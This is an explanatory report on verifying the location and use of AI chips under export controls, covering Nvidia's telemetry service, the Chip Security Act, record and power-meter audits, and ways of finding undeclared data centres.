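Nvidia already offers a service that does some of this, called Fleet Intelligence, which became generally available in May 2026. A data centre's operator installs a small program, called an agent, on its servers. The agent collects each accelerator's power draw, temperature, utilisation, faults, network link status and software versions, and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. According to Nvidia, the agent can read data but not change a server's settings, and customers can inspect its source code.

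The service also checks the chips' integrity every day, or whenever the operator asks, using the signed measurements and reference values described above. It does this only for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, not for Hopper, the older generation that includes the H100. This seems to be a limit of the service rather than the chips, since the H100 demonstrations relied on signatures from the chips. For now, the Johor server could send Fleet Intelligence normal temperatures every day without proving that it contained any H100s. The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026) reports Nvidia's claim that the software verifies where each chip is and that it is genuine. Proving that a Hopper chip is genuine would need some other evidence.

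The evidence of location is less clear. Operators can view their servers by zone, a group enrolled at the same physical or cloud location, but a zone may be only the operator's own label. The agent can also collect internet addresses and timestamps, according to Geo News' *New Nvidia software to help trace AI chips' location*. Exame (2026) says that in December 2025 Reuters described a version that estimated a chip's country from how long it took to communicate with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia has not said which method audits will use, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The choice matters because the operator controls the machine on which the agent runs and might be able to feed the agent a false address or temperature, though it could not forge the chip's signature.

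Accounts also differ on what Nvidia sees. Jacobs writes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the company can tell if its chips turn up where they are not allowed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer. Business Standard quotes Nvidia as saying that the tool lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". This could mean only that an operator shows a BIS officer its own dashboard.

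The software was optional at first, so Jacobs doubted that it would do much against smuggling. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia would have to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, which get preferred access to scarce chips. It is unclear whether existing partners must enrol. On 30 November Nvidia announced the wider requirement for neoclouds outside the United States. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) notes that the company had not said when the requirement would start, which generations of chips it would cover or what would happen to a neocloud that refused.

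A requirement that applies only to neoclouds also leaves out buyers that don't rent out their chips. A company that claimed to be buying for its own use, as Company-1 allegedly did, might not have to install anything.

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 accelerators, but the share covered is unclear without the total. If neoclouds outside the United States own 200,000 Nvidia accelerators, the service could cover half of them, and if they own 2 million, at most about 5 percent. Some of the covered chips may be in the United States, since the American company Lambda was among the first users. Nvidia's post introducing the service also mentions that the company runs hundreds of thousands of accelerators in its own cloud, so its own fleet exceeds the 100,000 minimum in its claim. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies a world stock of roughly 22 million H100 equivalents. If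 each covered chip counts as one H100, 100,000 chips are less than half of 1 percent of that stock.

Even a high percentage could mislead, because operators with nothing to hide are the most likely to volunteer. An operator could also install the agent on only 9,000 of its 10,000 chips. To detect that, Nvidia or BIS would have to compare each customer's enrolled serial numbers with the sales records and ask about any chips that are not enrolled.

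### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to making a check of this kind compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the bill's supporters needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. It was not yet law, because Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

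The Chip Security Act would not necessarily require delay checks. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the March text, which tells the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. The mechanism may be software, firmware, hardware or "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists another option, "company attestations", which are a company's own assurances and don't provide the evidence that a chip's signature does. The strength of the evidence therefore depends heavily on which mechanism the department chooses.

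Rehman objects that "periodic" does not mean random or unannounced, so an operator might have time to prepare. She also considers the deadline too long. The bill first gave the department 180 days, but the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) extended that to a year, and the March text kept the year. A year seems ample if, as Transformer reports, the keys are already in Nvidia's chips and IAPS thinks the rollout could take as little as six months. But it would be short if the department wanted new hardware, which usually takes two to three years to design.

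Chipmakers have questioned whether tracking is possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor who used to design chips, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it. He is recalling conversations and has nothing in writing, but Nvidia's announcement of 30 November makes the claim of infeasibility harder to sustain. Trade associations also want proof that the technology works on a global scale before the law requires it. This demand is more reasonable, because chips that are where their owners say they are often fail a strict delay check. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, calls the demand a Catch-22, since nobody can test a global system without deploying one. A trial in a few countries,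 with no penalties for failed checks, would get around this problem.

The security objection is mainly about remote shutdown. In August 2025 Nvidia argued that its chips should have no kill switches or backdoors because hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). A delay check requires neither a kill switch nor a backdoor. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours location checks, told Semiconductor Engineering that verification adds no real new opening for attackers, but that a power to disable chips remotely could. He may be a little too confident, because a data centre has to let the landmarks' messages through its firewall. Some supporters want more than verification. Foster plans a separate bill that would require chips to have a licence to operate, and the implementation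 plan suggests slowing or disabling chips that fail their checks once the system has proved accurate.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* warns that tracking could expose the sites it is supposed to protect. A delay check reveals a chip's region, not its address, and doesn't access the data on the chip. But a central file of regions, owners and serial numbers would interest a spy or a competitor. The verifying body could store less, such as only the date each chip last proved it was outside the restricted countries.

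Foreign customers may distrust American chips that report anything to an American agency, and may buy from Huawei instead. Chinese authorities have already questioned Nvidia about the security of its chips. Transformer notes that Huawei was still far behind in quality and scale, which limits how many buyers would switch for now. The March text would also let the Commerce Department accept on-site audits from customers who refuse to connect their chips to a landmark, though inspections cost more and happen less often.

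## What can usage logs, access records and electricity data reveal?

An H100 in Johor that passes every location challenge could still be used by a customer the operator never declared. Data centres keep many records that might expose this, but the operator controls most of them and can edit them. The auditor therefore looks for records of the same event kept by different organisations. If somebody at the data centre secretly sells 63 servers, they can easily delete them from the inventory, but it is much harder to make the electricity company's meter, the carrier's collection note and the manufacturer's warranty file match.

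### Matching the records

The auditor first has the tedious job of linking records that use different identifiers. The scheduler, the software that assigns computing jobs to chips, identifies a machine by a network name such as "node 0417". The inventory uses serial numbers, the door system uses badge numbers and the bills use customer accounts. The auditor needs a list that links all of these and dates every change, because technicians move and rename machines. The systems' clocks must also agree, or a server may appear to have run a job an hour after it left the building.

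The auditor can then follow one event through several records. Suppose the operator says a server failed on 4 May and left for repair on 6 May. The chips' logs should show faults by the 4th, and the scheduler should have stopped sending them jobs. Badge records should show someone entering the hall on the 6th, and the repair depot should have a receipt with the same serial numbers. If the chips ran normally until the minute they lost power, the auditor has reason to doubt the operator's account.

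The table gives the traces that three kinds of violation should leave. Telemetry here means the readings that software collects automatically from each chip.

| Record | Declared chips removed | Undeclared chips added | Undeclared tenant | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler | No jobs on those chips, or invented ones | Jobs on machines missing from the inventory | Jobs from an account that matches no declared customer | Whoever runs the servers |
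| Chip telemetry | Silence, or copied readings | Unknown serial numbers | Heavy use when no declared job is running | Whoever runs the servers, unless the chip signs the data |
| Customer bills | Fewer chip-hours for sale than the inventory implies | More chip-hours sold than the declared chips could supply | Payments from an unlisted company or an intermediary | Operator and customer together; their banks have separate records |
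| Network traffic | Less traffic at those racks | Traffic on connections that should be unused | Large transfers to unfamiliar addresses | Operator; the internet provider has its own totals |
| Door and login records | Visits with no matching repair | Visits with no matching installation | Logins by unknown people | Building owner for doors, server owner for logins |
| Equipment movements | Crates leaving without a repair or sale | Deliveries without a declared purchase | Usually nothing | Operator; carriers and customs have copies |
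| Repairs | "Failed" chips that no depot received | Repairs to unlisted serial numbers | Usually nothing | Operator; the manufacturer has warranty records |
| Electricity meters | Less load than the declared work needs | More load than the declared work needs | More load than the declared jobs explain, if the operator hides the tenant's jobs | Operator for meters inside; the electricity company for the main one |

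Nvidia's monitoring agent could supply much of the telemetry. According to NVIDIA (2026), the agent's readings include memory, disk and network use, and the containers (packaged programs) on each machine. The agent can also send these readings to other software at the site, so an auditor could collect them without using Nvidia's cloud service.

Some mismatches only show up in totals. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 accelerators, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Its scheduler logs record 6 million chip-hours of jobs, but its bills cover only 5.4 million. The other 600,000 equal 833 chips running all month. If the chips are H100s, that is more than the 757 a data centre can rent to Chinese customers without a licence under the November 2026 rule. The unbilled hours may have gone on the operator's own tests, free trials or failed jobs that were refunded, so the auditor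 asks for evidence of each and examines any hours still unexplained.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* sets a similar goal for a treaty, under which a data centre would show that it has too few unverified chip-hours for a violation. Shavit's example of a forbidden training run needs 314 H100s for a year, about 3 percent of this site's capacity, so accounts of chip-hours with a 5 percent error couldn't rule it out.

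In November 2026, journalists used the same method to expose a diversion without entering a data centre. A Chinese company, Shanghai Shuoyao, had offered an Nvidia server rack as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan, and the lender's filings included the serial number. Bloomberg entered the number in a public warranty database, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. The database listed the maker, Gigabyte, and a model that matched a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that Gigabyte's Malaysian customer had received the rack as a sample unit in late 2025.

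The borrower had a reason to describe the rack accurately, since the bank was lending against it. Insurance policies and warranty claims are useful to auditors for the same reason. But the serial number didn't show who had moved the rack from Malaysia to Shanghai. The data centre has ties to Alice Huang, who used to run Megaspeed. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia's Blackwell chips found at China data center linked to Alice Huang* reports that Bloomberg found no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted the equipment, and that the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist that month.

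### Counting chips with an electricity meter

Power accounting compares the electricity a site uses with what its declared chips should draw:

site load = overhead factor × number of chips × [idle power + utilisation × (full power − idle power)]

The overhead factor is the site's total load divided by the load of its servers. It is above 1 because, as iTnews Asia's *Can Malaysia meet the new demands from AI computing?* explains, electricity passes through transformers, switchgear and backup supplies on its way to the chips, and the site also has to power its cooling.

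A hypothetical site has 10,000 accelerators running at 60 percent utilisation. Each draws 0.4 kilowatts when idle and 1.3 kilowatts at full power, including its share of the rest of the server, and the site's overhead factor is 1.3. These are round figures for illustration, though 1.3 kilowatts fits an eight-chip server that draws about 10. Each chip then draws 0.94 kilowatts on average, so the servers draw 9.4 megawatts and the whole site draws 12.2.

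If 500 chips disappear and the rest work as before, the site's load falls to 11.6 megawatts. But all 10,000 chips would draw the same amount at about 55 percent utilisation, and a customer finishing a project could easily cause a fall of that size. Adding 500 undeclared chips would look like a rise in utilisation to about 65 percent. Cooler weather can also lower the reading by the same 5 percent as a loss of 500 chips, if it reduces the overhead factor from 1.3 to 1.235.

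To tell missing chips from idle ones, the auditor has to measure the power draw at a known utilisation, with a meter on the servers' own supply so that cooling doesn't affect the result. The operator could run the same demanding program on every chip for ten minutes. Ten thousand chips would draw 13 megawatts, and 9,500 would draw 12.35. The test would use about 1,700 chip-hours, worth about $5,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. Customers would also lose time saving and restarting their work.

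The auditor also needs to know how much power one chip draws at that site, since an error of 5 percent in this figure would hide the whole loss. The auditor can measure this by switching off a few servers that inspectors have already opened and checked, and seeing how far the load falls.

Meters on individual racks would avoid most of the disruption. An idle eight-chip server still draws 3.2 kilowatts, so a rack with four servers should never fall below 12.8 kilowatts. If one server were missing, the rack's power draw would fall to 9.6 kilowatts the next time the other three were idle. A single missing chip would lower the minimum by only 3 percent, which is easier to overlook.

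An operator could defeat any of these measurements by putting an electric heater where the chips used to be. The test should therefore also require the chips to return correct answers, which a heater can't do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fuller version for treaties. Inspectors would rerun parts of the declared jobs on a computer cluster that both sides trust, then check that the declared work adds up to the total that power sensors imply. The method could work with existing chips, but Baker and colleagues note that researchers still have to predict how much power a given job should use, build suitable sensors and design server enclosures that resist tampering.

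### Did OBON have enough electricity?

A cruder test is to check whether a buyer has enough electricity to run the hardware it has bought, which a seller can do without visiting the site. According to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, officials say Nvidia should have noticed that OBON, the reported buyer in the Supermicro case, lacked the roughly 100 megawatts of data-centre space its servers needed.

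The prices of other deals provide a check on the figure. The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chinese AI Company Worked Around U.S. Rules* reports that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat paid about $100 million for 32 racks of 72 chips, or $43,000 a chip. ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300* reports that the Japanese neocloud Datasection agreed to pay $272 million for 5,000 B200s ($54,000 a chip) and $521 million for 10,000 B300s ($52,000 a chip).

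At these prices, $2.5 billion buys 46,000 to 58,000 accelerators, or about 5,700 to 7,200 eight-chip servers. If each chip draws 1.3 kilowatts at full power and the overhead factor is 1.3, the servers would need 78 to 97 megawatts. The officials' figure is therefore plausible, though the exact number depends on which models OBON bought.

That was a lot of electricity for Thailand, which had about 350 megawatts of working data-centre capacity in 2024, according to Mondaq's *Thailand Data Center Entry Kit*. Bangkok had about 105 megawatts in buildings that rent space to any company and let it choose its own network provider. A 100-megawatt campus near the city needed a loan of $880 million, which Bloomberg's *Thai Data Center Project Gets Record $880 Million Loan* (2026) describes as the largest ever for a Thai data centre. TechNode Global's *B Grimm, Digital Edge to invest $1b in Thai data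 center* (2025) reported that the owners expected to open the campus in late 2026, after the alleged shipments.

OBON did have a real data-centre project. OneAsia (2024) announced in May that OBON would install several "4K" clusters of H100s, apparently meaning about 4,000 chips each, at its Bangkok site. Structure Research's *OBON partners with OneAsia for AI initiative in Bangkok, Thailand* (2024) described the contract as "multi-megawatt". Each cluster would need about 7 megawatts, and OBON's alleged purchases would have filled 11 to 14 such clusters.

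The test would not have revealed a problem at first. The $99.7 million that Company-1 spent with Supermicro in the 2024 financial year would buy roughly 2,000 chips, which need 3 to 4 megawatts. But prosecutors say servers worth $510 million went to China in about three weeks of 2025, and those would have needed another 16 to 20 megawatts. A seller would have had to repeat the test as the orders grew.

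Nvidia rejects the officials' criticism. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg that a "startup's growth plan in a friendly nation is an opportunity for America", and that start-ups can use servers to raise money for data-centre space. This is a reasonable explanation for servers that arrive some months before the building is ready, but it explains two years of growing purchases less well. A seller could accommodate honest start-ups by delivering each batch of servers only after the previous one was running.

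Smugglers could also get around the test by splitting their purchases among shell companies. Fifty companies buying 1,000 chips each would need only 1.7 megawatts apiece, and none would stand out. A buyer with plenty of electricity would also pass, even if it planned to send the chips elsewhere.

### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia intends to collect the figures for this kind of comparison from every data centre. On 12 November 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said a planned law would require operators to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. He said some tenants had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and later re-exported them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). Of 117 approved data-centre projects, 55 were operating.

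Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* says the idea has merit but also flaws, including the variation in how much power chips draw and the lack of physical audits. The Vanguard USA quotes Tom's Hardware as saying that working out the number of chips from power use alone is "virtually impossible". The formula supports this, because with the values above, a site drawing 12.2 megawatts could contain anywhere from about 7,200 chips at full power to 23,500 idle ones.

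The data could still expose a large shortfall. Suppose an operator imports 10,000 chips, and six months later its site draws 3 megawatts. That is enough power for only about 5,800 chips, even if all of them are idle. At least 4,200 chips must be switched off or gone, and an inspector could ask to see them. The inspector would need serial numbers to check that they were the imported chips, and Johari did not say whether operators would have to disclose those numbers.

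The disclosure will cover only chips that are subject to US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). This makes power accounting harder, because an operator that had sent 3,000 controlled chips abroad could attribute the site's high electricity use to other chips it did not have to declare. Auditors would need a count of all the large equipment in the building, or separate meters for the controlled chips.

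Johari also plans to bill operators for electricity capacity they reserve but don't use. This would discourage companies from reserving capacity just to make a chip order look credible, although the cost might be small compared with the profit from smuggling.

Malaysia's Digital Ministry expects to introduce the data-centre bill in Parliament in 2027. The trade ministry doesn't have details of the operators' Chinese customers. On 1 December, The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reported that Malaysia had asked the United States for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips. An independent list of importers would show which operators had left chips out of their disclosures.

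### Telling one kind of work from another

Power and network data might also show what the chips are doing. When thousands of chips train one model, they usually calculate in step and then exchange results, so the cluster's power use rises and falls regularly and a lot of data moves between the chips. When chips answer users' questions, their load follows demand, and the text they send out amounts to far less data. This distinction is also useful to BIS, whose remote access rule exempts computing power that runs only commercial recommender systems.

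A cheat can blur these patterns by filling the pauses in training with useless calculations or by running both kinds of work together. Some training methods also have the model write many answers, which looks much like serving users. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that classifying work from power use and similar measurements is "likely difficult" when a state is trying to deceive the inspectors. It says temporary access to the operator's code could make this feasible, because inspectors could record how known jobs behave on the same machines.

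This is an expert judgement, not a measured error rate. Researchers could measure one by training a classifier on labelled jobs from several sites and testing it on data from a site not used in training, including new types of model and jobs that a hostile team had disguised. They would need to report accuracy on the unfamiliar and disguised jobs separately, because a classifier that is right 99 percent of the time on familiar jobs might fail on the ones an inspector cares about.

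Baker and colleagues consider tapping the network connections between chips and comparing the captured data with the declared job. This would give inspectors much more detail than a power meter. However, designing suitable taps is still a research problem, as is proving from the data that a cluster ran only the declared job.

Limiting the connections between groups of chips would avoid the need to classify anything. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and a very slow one to the outside. Suppose a group produces 100,000 words or word fragments a second, at 4 bytes each, and inspectors allow ten times that rate, or 4 megabytes a second. If the group joined others to train a model with 100 billion parameters, it might have to send 200 gigabytes of updates at every step. Sending them would take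 about 14 hours, and training takes many thousands of steps.

If the operator compressed the updates a hundredfold, each step would take about eight minutes, so inspectors would have to tighten the limit as training methods improved. They would also need regular access to the building to check that nobody had added a cable.

### What a rental leaves behind

The Institute for Progress forecast in October 2026 that about 75 percent of China's overseas AI computing would be in Southeast Asia by the end of the year, according to The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule*. Hardware usually doesn't move when a customer starts renting computing power, but the rental does leave a contract, bills, logins, support requests and data transfers.

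How much these records reveal depends on who signed the contract. In the Jakarta deal, Indosat bought the racks only after it had found a customer, the Shanghai start-up INF Tech, which signed for the computing power itself. An auditor could have identified the user from the contract. In Osaka, according to ServerNews, sources told the Financial Times that Tencent was the user of Datasection's computing power and that a Tokyo company, NowNaw, acted as intermediary. Datasection refers only to a "major customer". Bills made out to NowNaw would not show an auditor that Tencent was the user.

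The auditor would then check the login records. User accounts may belong to Tencent staff, support requests may come from Tencent addresses, and activity may drop during Chinese public holidays. None of this is proof, because an engineer in Shenzhen can connect through a computer in Tokyo, and a Japanese company may employ Chinese staff. Network records may also miss the largest transfers, because Chinese companies sometimes carry data in and out of China on hard drives packed in suitcases, according to the Wall Street Journal. The auditor might still find a visitor's badge record and a log of someone connecting the drives to a server.

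The records may also be split among several companies. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data centre owned by YTL. In such an arrangement, the building's owner would normally have the door records and main electricity meter, and the company running the chips would have the job and billing records. The customer might be the only one that knows which of its engineers used the chips and for what. Auditing only the building's owner could show that the racks were busy, but not who was using them.

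### What auditors are not allowed to read

An analyst at MBSB Research told The Star, in comments carried by The Straits Times, that most data-centre operators have signed confidentiality agreements with their clients, and that companies which only provide the building may know little about the final users. These companies can no longer assume that their ignorance protects them. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025) warns that US export controls apply to the chips "in perpetuity", so even a foreign operator that only hosts a tenant's servers may be liable. Operators could require tenants in future contracts to identify their users and let an auditor check.

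Customers have good reasons to object to a fuller search. Their programs, training data and finished models may be worth more than the servers, and a bank's or hospital's files contain other people's private information. If network traffic is encrypted, an auditor can usually learn how much data moved, when and between which addresses, but not what it contained. Some chips can also encrypt a job's memory while the job runs, so even the data centre's operator can't read it.

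An auditor can check most of the records in the table without opening a customer's files. Serial numbers, chip-hours, payments, door times and power readings are enough to look for missing chips, and account names and ownership papers can help identify a tenant. But these records can't show what a job computed, so an auditor has to examine the job itself to check a claim to the recommender exemption.

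The MBSB analyst suggests a secure channel for reporting customer names and chip counts to the authorities. Baker and colleagues suggest that equipment both sides have vetted could analyse a computing job confidentially and check it against what the operator declared. Until such equipment exists, the options are to let a trusted person read the customer's code or to accept the customer's word about what it does.

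## How could chips at an undeclared site be found?

A verifying body can use logs, meters and signed replies only to check what an operator has declared. To detect other chips, it can subtract the number of chips it has located from the number that factories made. This may show that chips are missing, but to find them the body must search for the buildings, deliveries and people that a hidden cluster needs.

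### Chips made minus chips found

Suppose factories have made 8 million accelerators. Inspectors have verified 7.3 million at declared sites, 250,000 are in transit, 300,000 are in sellers' warehouses, and owners have scrapped 50,000. The balance is:

unaccounted for = 8,000,000 − (7,300,000 + 250,000 + 300,000 + 50,000) = 100,000

A 2 percent error in the production total is 160,000 chips, so the true number of unaccounted-for chips could be anything from zero to 260,000. Inspectors couldn't tell from this balance whether a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips existed. To detect one, they would need to know production to within about 1 percent, or 0.1 percent for a cluster of 10,000, even if every other figure were exact.

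Public estimates of chip production are not very accurate. Epoch AI bases its estimates on earnings reports, company disclosures and media coverage (*Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*). In April 2026, it found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from its "Other" category (*Changelog*, 2026). The correction lowered its estimate of the world total by about 1 million H100 equivalents, or 5 percent, which is more than its central estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China through 2025.

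*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million are in China, and about 3.4 million belong to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work could reduce the unexplained number to around a million. This is a weak limit, because a million chips could fill ten very large data centres. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal which building it is in.

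A few companies hold much better figures. TSMC makes almost all of the advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, so their sales can be used to check TSMC's numbers. For example, a B200 needs eight stacks of memory, so 8 million stacks can supply at most a million B200s. Nvidia's sales records alone would not be enough, because other companies design accelerators too. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the accelerators it builds with Google, at roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026.

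Server builders know who first bought each machine but don't readily disclose it. When reporters gave Gigabyte the serial number of the rack in Shanghai, it declined to identify the buyer, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell chips found at China data centre linked to Alice Huang* (2026). It disclosed that the customer was Malaysian only after the story had appeared. The Rakyat Post reports that Gigabyte had signed agreements barring resale to restricted destinations and has now asked the customer for an explanation. If regulators had every maker's serial numbers, they could compare lists of serial numbers instead of totals, and each unmatched number would belong to a chip with a known first buyer.

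Older chips are the hardest to trace this way. Many changed hands before anyone proposed a register, their warranties have expired, and some of the resellers no longer exist. They are still worth hiding, because the price of servers with A100s, a chip from 2020, has tripled, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Hidden chips will not wear out soon either. If they failed at the 0.45 percent a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite, about 98 percent would still work after five years.

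### Buildings, heat and electricity

The table shows how much electricity three sizes of site would need, again assuming 1.3 kilowatts per accelerator and an overhead factor of 1.3. The cooling descriptions for the two smaller sites come from Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Accelerators | Eight-chip servers | Electricity at full power | Likely cooling equipment | What else looks like this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
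| 1,000 | 125 | 1.7 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 10,000 | 1,250 | 17 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Other data centres, some factories |
| 100,000 | 12,500 | 169 MW | Many such units | The largest data centres, smelters and cryptocurrency mines |

Cooling equipment is the best clue in a satellite photograph. Ten thousand H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and only 3 percent of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building would stand out. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks ordinary, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

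In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer tested a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten, who report the result, equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100s. Using the table's higher figure for power per chip, it would be about 6,000. They caution that the threshold rests on this one analysis. The test also covered only data centres that nobody was trying to hide.

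Such a program would also need a low false-alarm rate. If it wrongly flagged 1 percent of buildings in a region with a million, inspectors would have 10,000 to rule out. Images are also unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, so even a correctly detected data centre may not be the kind inspectors are looking for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Inspectors could visit that many, but they could hardly visit the 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

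Infrared images can help show whether a building is in use. Most buildings warm and cool over a day, but a data centre may stay at nearly the same temperature because its chips run all night. The satellite company SatVu says it can take heat images by day and night at a resolution of 3.5 metres, according to DataCentreNews UK. At that resolution, the roof of the 2,000-square-metre building would cover about 160 pixels, while a shipping container would be three or four pixels long and less than one wide. An operator could hide the heat by piping it into a river or by putting the chips in a factory that is already hot. Infrared images also cannot reveal chips in storage, because they give off no heat.

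Building a data centre underground would hide it from view, but the excavation could still be detected. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using the geophysical methods that intelligence agencies already use to find underground construction.

An electricity company can see a new load of 17 megawatts, especially one that barely changes between day and night. However, some factories, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. The United States alone has at least 137 such mines, averaging 75 megawatts each. The 1.7 megawatts that 1,000 chips draw is much less conspicuous, and would add only about 3 percent to the load of a factory that already draws 50 megawatts. The verifying body also needs the electricity company's records. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) mentions espionage as one way to get them. A site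 with its own generators would not appear in those records, though it would need fuel.

More efficient chips will make all these searches harder. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's data centre in Nebraska has the computing power of 199,000 H100s and supplies its computers with 237 megawatts, or about 1.2 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. It projects that in late 2028 the site will have 904,000 H100 equivalents running on 395 megawatts, or about 0.44 kilowatts each. At that efficiency, the computing power of 10,000 H100s would need only 4.4 megawatts, not counting cooling, well below the size at which Clymer's program succeeded.

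### Records, deliveries and informants

Companies that build openly leave many documents. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes finding 312 pages about OpenAI's Stargate project in a Texas permit database, filed under the name Longhorn Data Center. Epoch AI combines permits with satellite images. Its *Methodology* describes how researchers read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, then searched images of the county for buildings like Amazon's others.

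Epoch AI's catalogue of the largest sites accounts for about 3 million of the 20.2 million chips, or 15 percent. Epoch AI chose large, visible sites and did not try to find the rest, so this share does not measure how many hidden sites could be detected. The group told 404 Media, in *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that some data centres are too obscure to appear in news or databases, and that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to significant computing power. On the table's figures, a 100-megawatt site could hold 59,000 accelerators. Coverage is worse in China. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch AI's figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds because the data are incomplete and the country's computing infrastructure is opaque.

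Purchasing records can reveal much smaller sites. Baker and colleagues point out that data centres need many specialised components besides AI chips, so suppliers' documents may expose a hidden one. For example, C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists a contract at Peking University's health science centre that included an Nvidia switch for connecting AI chips at high speed. The New York Times searched loan documents that companies had registered with China's central bank and found nearly 400 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at three firms linked to Alice Huang (Zhao, Wee and colleagues, *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang*). At eight chips each, the servers would hold about 3,200 chips. A state running a secret programme could avoid creating such records by paying in cash instead of borrowing and by not publishing its contracts.

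Customs data can show servers moving between countries, but not which sites they went to. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Importers had little reason to hide the servers from Chinese customs, since selling them is legal in China. In October 2026, Malaysian officials seized 30 AI servers declared as electric components and worth $12.2 million, or about $407,000 each (Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026)). At roughly that price, the $3.2 billion gap would correspond to about 7,900 servers, or 63,000 accelerators.

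This conversion is an upper estimate, because some of the servers may have contained no AI chips. Goods that only passed through a Malaysian free-trade zone may also be missing from the export figures for legitimate reasons. Customs codes don't separate AI chips from other processors, so OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses a broader category instead. A gap worth billions of dollars is noticeable in the totals, but one shipment of 125 servers, enough for a site with 1,000 chips, would be too small to notice.

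Informants can expose a site of any size. Gregory Allen told Congress that journalists at The Information had interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each of which gave evidence of deals worth more than $100 million (Allen, in *Written Testimony*). Informants can also help confirm documents. Business Today reports that Bloomberg used Chinese filings to trace 22 Dell servers to a Shanghai company, then checked the serial numbers with someone familiar with the original sale (*Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility*).

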